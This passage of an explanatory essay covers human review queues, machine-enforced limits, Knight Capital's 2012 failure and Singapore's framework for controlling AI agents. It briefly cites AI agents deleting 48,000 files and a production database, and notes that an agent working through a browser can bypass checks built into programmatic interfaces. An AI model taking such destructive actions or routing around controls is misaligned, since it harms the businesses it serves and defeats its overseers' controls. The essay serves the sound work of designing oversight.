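This reply supports appeals and legal responsibility better than it supports bulk signatures. Even so, appeals reach few people. Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal a PxDx denial. At that rate, 300,000 denials would lead to 15,000 appeals, and nobody would look at the other 285,000 cases again. Appeal rights are compatible with Green's demand for evidence, because an organisation could give everyone who objects a full, independent review and also measure the quality of the decisions that nobody appeals.

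### Singapore's approach to agents

The laws on medical sign-off require a doctor to sign off on every denial, while recent guidance on agents assumes that people can't review every action. The 2026 Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, includes a companion report on managing the risks of agents. In it, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) write that as agents take on longer tasks, "it becomes impossible for humans to approve each action." They recommend that people instead make decisions at defined points, chosen by how risky, sensitive and reversible the action is. Between those points, the report allows for live monitoring, batch review and AI-assisted oversight.

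Singapore's own framework for agents, from its Infocomm Media Development Authority, names four kinds of action that should trigger a request for approval. For the refund agent, they might look like this:

- High-stakes decisions: a refund of €4,000.
- Irreversible actions: deleting a customer's account and order history.
- Outlier behaviour: a thirtieth refund to the same customer.
- Boundaries set by the user: any refund to a member of staff.

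These triggers suit rare and serious actions, but they could easily miss what happened at Cigna. A wrong denial of a $350 test is low-stakes for the insurer, can be reversed on appeal, and looks like thousands of others, so it would need a person's approval only if somebody had set a boundary that covered it. The harm comes from the number of such denials. State legislators who insist that a doctor review each one are responding to a real gap, though the review works only if the doctor has time to read the claim.

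"Review in batches" also needs a closer definition, because it can describe different practices. A person who compares 50 similar refunds to find the odd one out may notice something that a single case would not show. Cigna's doctors also worked in batches, according to the company's critics.

The companion report draws on evidence from companies that build agents, which benefit when customers have to approve fewer actions. Microsoft, for example, told a US government consultation that only uncertain or higher-impact actions should go to people. Still, Bengio and colleagues report some evidence that users oversee agents differently as they gain experience. Anthropic found that experienced users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt the agent more often. Relying on interruption in this way may be sensible for slow tasks, but it would not have helped against a deletion that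 took nine seconds.

Bengio and colleagues also recommend relaxing approval requirements once an agent has shown that it is reliable. This could easily become circular, because if reviewers approve nearly everything by reflex, the agent gets an almost perfect record, which the company then uses to justify even less review. To prevent this, somebody has to measure reliability without depending on the approvals.

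### How to test a review queue

A regulator could ask for four kinds of evidence about a queue, and each can mislead when used alone.

Planted errors, the canaries mentioned earlier, measure how much reviewers catch. If a reviewer approves one, the system has to withdraw it before it takes effect. If reviewers catch 60 out of 100, their true catch rate is probably between 50% and 69%, by the Wilson formula used earlier for auto mode's misses. The catch rate can also be used to estimate how many real errors got through. Reviewers who catch 60% of errors and correct 12 real ones in a week have probably missed about eight more. This estimate holds only if the planted errors are about as hard to spot as the real ones.

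They can also show that reviewers lack information. Suppose an auditor sent Cigna's doctors claims whose codes did not match the list but whose medical records justified the test. Doctors who saw only the codes could not recognise the error, however attentive they were.

Time per case is easy to collect because the software already records it. It can show that a review was too short, since nobody reads a two-page record in a second, but a long time proves little if the doctor was away from the desk. Averages can also mislead, because a doctor who spends ten minutes on each of five files and signs another 2,495 unread averages 1.2 seconds per file. A regulator should therefore ask for the distribution of times and whether the reviewer opened the file.

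Override rates measure how often reviewers disagree with the system, but they are as ambiguous as Claude Code's approval rates. An override rate becomes useful once the regulator knows how many errors remain after review. If reviewers correctly overrode 0.1% of decisions and 2% of final decisions are still wrong, the reviewers caught only about one error in 21.

An auditor can measure reviewers' accuracy by selecting finished decisions at random and giving them to an independent expert, who has the full file and enough time and does not know what the first reviewer decided. A legal commentary on Mondaq recommends that these samples bypass the normal queue, so that reviewers cannot predict which decisions will be checked. It also suggests looking for cases where an agent reached the right answer for the wrong reason, which a count of errors would miss.

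A sample without errors is weaker evidence than it may seem. Suppose that an expert examines 3,000 randomly chosen decisions and finds no serious error. If the true error rate is $p$, the probability of such a clean sample is $(1-p)^{3000}$. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result, set this probability at 5%:

$$(1-p)^{3000} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{3000} = 0.1\%$$

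Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the upper limit is about three divided by the sample size. At 5,000 decisions an hour, a rate of 0.1% would mean five serious errors an hour, or 120 a day. The true number could also be zero, since the sample is consistent with both. The next table assumes three minutes for each decision.

| Decisions sampled, with no serious error | Highest plausible error rate | Errors an hour at 5,000 decisions an hour | Expert's time |
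|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 50 | 15 hours |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 5 | 150 hours |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 0.5 | 1,500 hours |

Each tenfold gain in certainty takes ten times as much work. If one decision in 10,000 were seriously wrong, a sample of 3,000 would include no such errors about 74% of the time. Random sampling is therefore a poor way to find rare, serious errors. An auditor can improve the odds by sampling irreversible actions more heavily, but the most harmful of these still need a check before execution.

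A small sample is enough to detect common errors. If 5% of PxDx denials had been wrong, a random sample of 300 would have included about 15 wrong ones. An independent doctor who spent half an hour on each of the 300, with the patient's records, would have needed 150 hours to find them. At the reported average, Cigna's doctors spent about 100 hours on all 300,000 denials.

The auditor has to sample an agent's decisions repeatedly. Cigna's list stayed the same until somebody edited it, but a company may change its agent's model or instructions several times a year. A sample with no errors from before such a change is weak evidence about the decisions made after it.

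## Knight Capital and trading controls: limits enforced by machine

US federal law requires stockbrokers to check orders automatically before they leave the firm. Trading software can send thousands of orders in the time a person needs to read one. Knight Capital, a broker that accounted for about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares, lacked some of the required checks on 1 August 2012. It lost more than $460 million after about 45 minutes of unintended trading.

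Knight's software was a conventional trading program with no AI model, but like a fleet of agents, it acted much faster than people could review its actions.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US brokers, reconstructed the failure in an order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

### The eighth server

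Knight's order router, SMARS, split each customer's "parent" order into smaller "child" orders and sent those to exchanges. An old feature called Power Peg sent child orders until a counter showed that the parent order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left its code on the servers. In 2005, it moved the counter to another part of the router without retesting Power Peg. If anything restarted the feature, it would keep sending child orders after the parent order was complete.

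1. From 27 July 2012, Knight installed new code on SMARS's eight servers for a New York Stock Exchange programme that was due to start on 1 August. The new code reused a setting that had once switched on Power Peg.
2. A technician missed one of the eight servers. Nobody checked the installation, and Knight had no written procedure that required a check.
3. At about 8:01 on the morning of 1 August, an internal system began emailing staff about an error, "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 of these emails before the market opened at 9:30, and nobody acted on them.
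4. Once trading began, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth, the reused setting started Power Peg, which kept sending child orders for parent orders that were already complete.
5. Staff searched for the fault while SMARS kept trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven working servers, which started Power Peg there too.

SMARS turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, nearly 1,500 a second. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own.

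Knight had almost an hour and a half after the emails began to find the mistake. The SEC concluded that Knight could have prevented the losses by monitoring the emails, but Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. Anyone who did would still have had to realise that a message about a feature retired nine years earlier was urgent. A second technician checking the installation would have had the much easier task of noticing that one of the eight servers lacked the new code.

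### Why watching the trades did not help

As soon as the market opened, senior staff saw a large position building up in the "33 Account", where Knight temporarily held trades that its systems could not match to an order. Because the account held positions from several sources, they could not quickly tell where the buildup came from.

Knight's main monitoring tool, PMON, showed positions only after the trades had happened. It raised no automatic alerts and did not display the limits, so a person had to know each limit to notice that a position had exceeded it. It also fell behind when trading was heavy, and its reports became inaccurate.

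A better screen might have shortened the search for the cause, but it could not have cancelled the trades. Each trade was a deal with another party, and Knight could offset it only by making an opposite trade at whatever price was available. By then its own orders had affected those prices. In 37 stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of the trading, and the price moved by more than 10%.

The loss averaged about $10 million a minute over the 45 minutes. A reviewer who needed three minutes to judge a trade, as in the earlier refund queue, would have made the first decision after Knight had lost about $30 million.

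The 33 Account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected it to any system that could stop orders. The unwanted positions grew by an average of almost $2.5 million a second, so an automatic stop at $2 million would have taken effect after about a second, though trading was uneven and orders already sent could have pushed the position somewhat higher.

### What brokers must check before an order leaves

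The SEC's market access rule had been in force for a year by then. It requires brokers to have automated controls "reasonably designed" to block several kinds of order before they reach the market. The table compares these controls with what Knight had.

| Required control | How it works | Knight on 1 August 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Credit and capital limits | Blocks an order that would take a customer, or the whole firm, above a preset total | Had no firm-wide limit that could block orders |
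| Price and size limits | Rejects orders at an unreasonable price or size, singly or over a short period | Had a price limit, but it did not cover the 212 orders, which arrived before the market opened |
| Duplicate check | Rejects orders that appear to repeat earlier ones | Did not compare the orders leaving SMARS with those entering it |

Suppose a customer orders 100 shares, and the router sends child orders for 40, 40 and 20. If all three are filled, a fourth order is unnecessary, and a running total is enough to reject it. Another part of Knight's order system recognised that the parent orders were complete but did not pass this information to SMARS.

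Knight also had checks earlier in the chain, but they could not catch an error that arose inside SMARS. The SEC faulted the firm for lacking a check immediately before orders went to the market.

Brokers must apply such controls even when customers send orders directly through the broker's connection, according to the SEC's adopting release, *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010). The Code of Federal Regulations (2011) adds that firms should set finer limits by sector or security where appropriate. For example, a firm-wide limit of $100 million could include a $5 million limit for any one company's shares.

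Knight had reviewed its compliance with the rule, but mostly by listing its existing controls and confirming that they worked as intended. It did not consider what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. The firm also had a warning in October 2011, when it mistakenly used test data to generate price quotes and lost nearly $7.5 million. It fixed the system involved but did not broadly consider whether its other systems could send erroneous orders.

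Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, which the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the rule. The case is strong evidence that monitoring after a trade is too slow for this kind of fault, but weaker evidence of how well the required limits work. Knight lacked those limits where it needed them, and failures that limits stop early rarely lead to public investigations.

### Circuit breakers and kill switches

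The market access rule limits individual firms, while a circuit breaker halts trading for everyone when prices move too far. According to *Stock Market Circuit Breakers*, on the US government's website for investors, the whole market currently halts for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 share index falls 7% or 13% from the previous day's close before 3:25 p.m. A fall of 20% ends trading for the day. Another mechanism, limit up-limit down, restricts sudden price moves in single stocks.

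A market-wide breaker would be poor protection against a fault like Knight's. The firm was buying some stocks and selling others, so the effects on an index would partly cancel out. Knight could also lose a great deal of its own money without the whole market falling by 7%.

A kill switch disconnects one system, either automatically or when a person uses it. Knight had an automatic one that shut down certain strategies of one trading group when their losses exceeded a limit, but SMARS had none. Staff could presumably have disconnected SMARS by hand, but the firm had no procedure for such incidents, and the SEC concluded that its technology staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect it. OpenAI's on-call staff lacked similar guidance when they let the hacking test continue in June 2026.

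If Knight had required staff to disconnect the router before looking for the cause, and they had done so after five minutes, the loss would have been about $51 million at the average pace. Even that loss is very large, so a kill switch operated by people works best as a backup to an automatic limit.

### A spending cap for the refund agent

A shop could apply the same idea to its refund agents. In this illustrative example, they normally pay 100 refunds of €40 an hour, around the clock, or €4,000 an hour. The shop sets a cap of €6,000 for any 60-minute period. Before each payment, ordinary software checks that

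$$S + R + a \le L$$

$S$ is the amount paid in the past hour, $R$ the amount set aside for payments already in progress, $a$ the proposed payment and $L$ the cap. Without $R$, ten agents that checked the total at the same moment could all pay, even if only €40 remained under the cap. Knight's position limits had a similar flaw because they did not count outstanding orders.

A fault makes an agent send an extra €40 payment every two seconds, or €1,200 a minute. Genuine refunds in the past hour already total €4,000, which leaves €2,000 under the €6,000 hourly limit. The fault uses this up in 100 seconds with 50 payments, and the software refuses the next one. If there had been no refunds in the past hour, the fault could have made 150 payments, so the loss can't exceed €6,000.

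This holds only if payments stay blocked until a person restarts them. If the software resumed automatically when old payments dropped out of the 60-minute total, the agents could pay out up to €6,000 every hour, or €144,000 in a day.

The alternative is a queue in which people review each refund. At three minutes a case, 100 refunds an hour would fully occupy five reviewers, so the shop employs six to keep up.

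If reviewers check refunds before payment, the fault adds 1,800 requests an hour to a queue that can handle 120. Even if the reviewers approved everything, their pace would limit payments to €4,800 an hour. Genuine customers would also have to wait, because ten minutes of the fault would create a backlog that takes about two and a half hours to clear. If the reviewers instead approved each request in ten seconds, they could keep up, and the fault would cost €72,000 an hour.

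If reviewers check refunds after payment, the first faulty refund waits a little under two minutes on average, by the queueing formula used earlier, and then takes three minutes to review. By then the agent has paid out about €5,700, even if the reviewer recognises the fault in that first refund and can stop the agent.

| | Spending cap | Review before payment | Review after payment |
|---|---|---|---|
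| Reviewers on an ordinary day | None | Six | Six |
| Loss from the fault | €2,000 | Up to €4,800 an hour at three minutes a case | About €5,700 before the first decision |
| A single wrong refund of €40 | Passes | A reviewer may catch it | A reviewer may catch it, but the money has gone |

A reviewer would probably become suspicious after a few identical refunds, so advance review could make the losses much smaller. The queue can also catch a single wrong refund, which the cap cannot. But for a shop that loses €40 on such a mistake, paying six people to find it would rarely be worthwhile.

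Finer caps would reduce the loss further, as the market access rule's limits for individual securities do for brokers. If all the faulty refunds went to one customer, a cap of €200 per customer would stop them after five payments, and other customers could still receive their refunds.

### Permissions as rules that software enforces

Besides capping spending, a company can limit which actions an agent may take, on which systems and how often. South recommends that services leave access decisions to a dedicated authorisation server instead of each writing its own logic. Administrators can then set one central policy, and users don't have to approve every tool separately. South also wants agents to have their own identities and to prove what a user has authorised them to do. Currently, an agent often acts under the user's identity, so a service can't easily apply a stricter limit to the agent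 than to the person.

Such permissions can expire, and an administrator can revoke them. Revocation works as a kill switch for an agent's access to a service, even if the agent keeps running.

AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* describes how to combine machine-enforced rules with human review. Developers sort actions into three tiers by their impact and by whether the company can reverse them. For the refund agent, the tiers might look like this:

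| Tier | Example | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous | A refund of €40 | The agent pays |
| Notify | A refund of €400 | The agent pays, and staff receive a notice |
| Approve | A refund of €4,000 | The agent waits for a person |

Developers write the tiers in Cedar, a language for access rules, and a gateway between the agent and its tools applies them before an action runs. AWS also advises companies to monitor the length of the approval queue and set time limits. A request that exceeds its limit should go to a second reviewer or trigger a safe default, which is refusal for an irreversible action.

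Staff who receive hundreds of notices from the middle tier may read them as rarely as Knight's staff read their emails. A separate cap on the total value of "notify" refunds would limit the loss before anyone reads the notices.

A rate limit, which caps the number of actions in a given period, protects against faults that involve no payment. The Claude Code agent deleted 48,000 files in under two minutes, and a limit of 20 deletions a minute would have stopped it after the first 20. That limit would not have helped PocketOS, whose agent deleted the database with a single request. Deleting a database has to require approval every time.

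### Singapore's framework for agents in finance

In July 2026, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), which is both central bank and financial regulator, published a similar design with banks and technology companies. It is called Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime (SAFR), and Fintech News Singapore reports that it is for agents that act, for example by initiating payments, submitting trading orders or approving credit. Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents* (2026) describes its components. A supplier payment would go through them as follows:

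1. The agent submits a structured record of what it intends to do, why, and on what evidence.
2. The system checks that the agent is on the bank's register.
3. It retrieves the rules that apply to the payment, which can come from regulations, the bank's policies or the customer's own instructions.
4. A "disposition engine" compares the payment with those rules and chooses to deny it, escalate it to a person, execute it automatically or observe it.
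5. The system adds the decision to a log that nobody can alter without leaving a trace.

If the customer has authorised payments of up to €10,000 to known suppliers, an ordinary invoice can go through without review, while a payment to a new supplier goes to a person. Reviewers see only payments outside the limits. The rules should rely on facts the bank can verify, such as the amount and the payee, rather than the agent's stated reason.

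Rajah & Tann Asia say companies have applied SAFR in areas including payments, wealth management and client communication, but give no figures for errors or losses. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MAS publishes agentic AI safeguards for financial institutions* (2026) stresses that the framework is neither regulatory guidance nor a supervisory expectation.

MAS's guidelines on AI risk, issued on 7 October 2026, set supervisory expectations for all financial institutions and cover all forms of AI. The Straits Times' *Financial institutions must remain accountable for use of third-party AI tools* (2026) reports that institutions should consider how much autonomy an AI system has when assessing its risk, and should apply stricter controls to uses such as credit decisions. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*, the parts on oversight and risk management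 apply from October 2027 and those on life-cycle controls from October 2028.

The guidelines let banks choose controls in proportion to their risks. The Business Times' *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector* (2026) reports that MAS will consult the industry in 2027 on what further guidance agents need. Singapore therefore has a design for machine-enforced limits on financial agents but does not yet require them, whereas the market access rule requires such limits of US brokers.

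### McKinsey's figure for the cost of oversight

Cost is one reason to send human reviewers only the cases outside the limits. *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, a Business Times opinion article by Wei You Pan of the database company MongoDB, cites a McKinsey finding that human oversight made up 70 to 75% of a banking agent's variable running costs.

The figure comes from McKinsey's *Where AI agents pay off* (2026) and describes an agent that performs a customer-service task. Fees for using the AI model account for another 20 to 25%. The article does not include the number of banks or agents the estimate covers, or McKinsey's method for calculating it. The percentages exclude fixed costs, such as infrastructure and maintenance staff. McKinsey says model fees can be significant for work such as writing code, so oversight may be a smaller share there.

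The figure is best treated as one consultancy's example. McKinsey also advises companies that adopt agents, and MongoDB sells them software. Still, the example shows how quickly review can become most of the cost of an agent whose model is cheap to run. If oversight costs were proportional to the number of reviews, halving the reviews would cut this agent's variable costs by 35 to 38%.

Agents may still be economical with human review. For opening a bank account, McKinsey expects experts to review 10 to 20% of an agent's runs. In an illustration that includes several teams of human overseers, it estimates that the total cost per customer can fall from $50–150 to $10–30.

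### What limits miss, and what they stop by mistake

A limit can restrict only what software can measure. Sending a confidential file to the wrong person costs nothing and counts as one email, so caps on spending and email volume are unlikely to stop it. A spending cap also would not stop an agent from unfairly refusing a loan, because a refusal pays out no money. For harms like these, a company can restrict which files the agent can open or which decisions it can make, but some cases within those boundaries will still need judgement from a person or a model.

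Small losses within a cap can also add up. Suppose a fault makes the refund agents overpay by €1,500 an hour. This brings total refunds to €5,500 an hour, still below the cap, and the shop loses €36,000 a day. A second cap on any seven-day period, set 10% above the usual total, would stop the overpayments in just under two days, after a loss of about €67,000. An overpayment of €100 an hour would stay below both caps, and the shop would have to find it by comparing refunds with returned goods.

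Splitting work among agents can create the same gap. South warns that there is no clear mechanism for narrowing permissions each time an agent passes a task to sub-agents. If ten sub-agents each received a fresh budget of €6,000, the possible loss would be €60,000. The shop can avoid this by making them all share one budget. Brokers still make a similar mistake. FINRA, which supervises US brokers, criticises firms in its *Market Access Rule* for relying on several separate controls without considering them together.

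FINRA also found firms whose limits were unreasonable for their business, and firms without adequate procedures for ending temporary increases. Excessive limits can persist because people complain the same day if a limit blocks legitimate work, but nobody complains about one that is ten times too high until something goes wrong. A company can set its first limit slightly above the level of its busiest ordinary hour, then send test payments past it to confirm that the block works.

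Some agents may be able to avoid the checkpoint. South points out that an agent that uses a web browser as a person would, by clicking buttons, bypasses controls built into the interfaces that programs normally use. A cap in the shop's refund tool would not stop such an agent from opening the payment company's website and sending the money from there. The payment company would have to enforce the limit on the account.

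Stopping a service by mistake also does harm. If a manufacturer recalls a kettle and 400 customers ask for their €40 back within minutes, the cap blocks all payments after the first 50, so the other 350 customers and everyone else who is owed a refund have to wait. A stop can also be badly timed. A critic quoted in IFLR's *US market circuit breakers* argues that halting the stock market right after it opens makes no sense, because it has just been closed all night. The article suggests measuring the fall from the morning's opening price instead of the previous day's close.

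For the kettle recall, a person could raise the cap to €25,000 for the afternoon, with the increase expiring automatically that evening. That decision covers hundreds of refunds, so it is worth taking ten minutes to check that the recall is real. Whoever has to answer the customers' complaints should not make the decision, because they have a strong reason to approve the increase.
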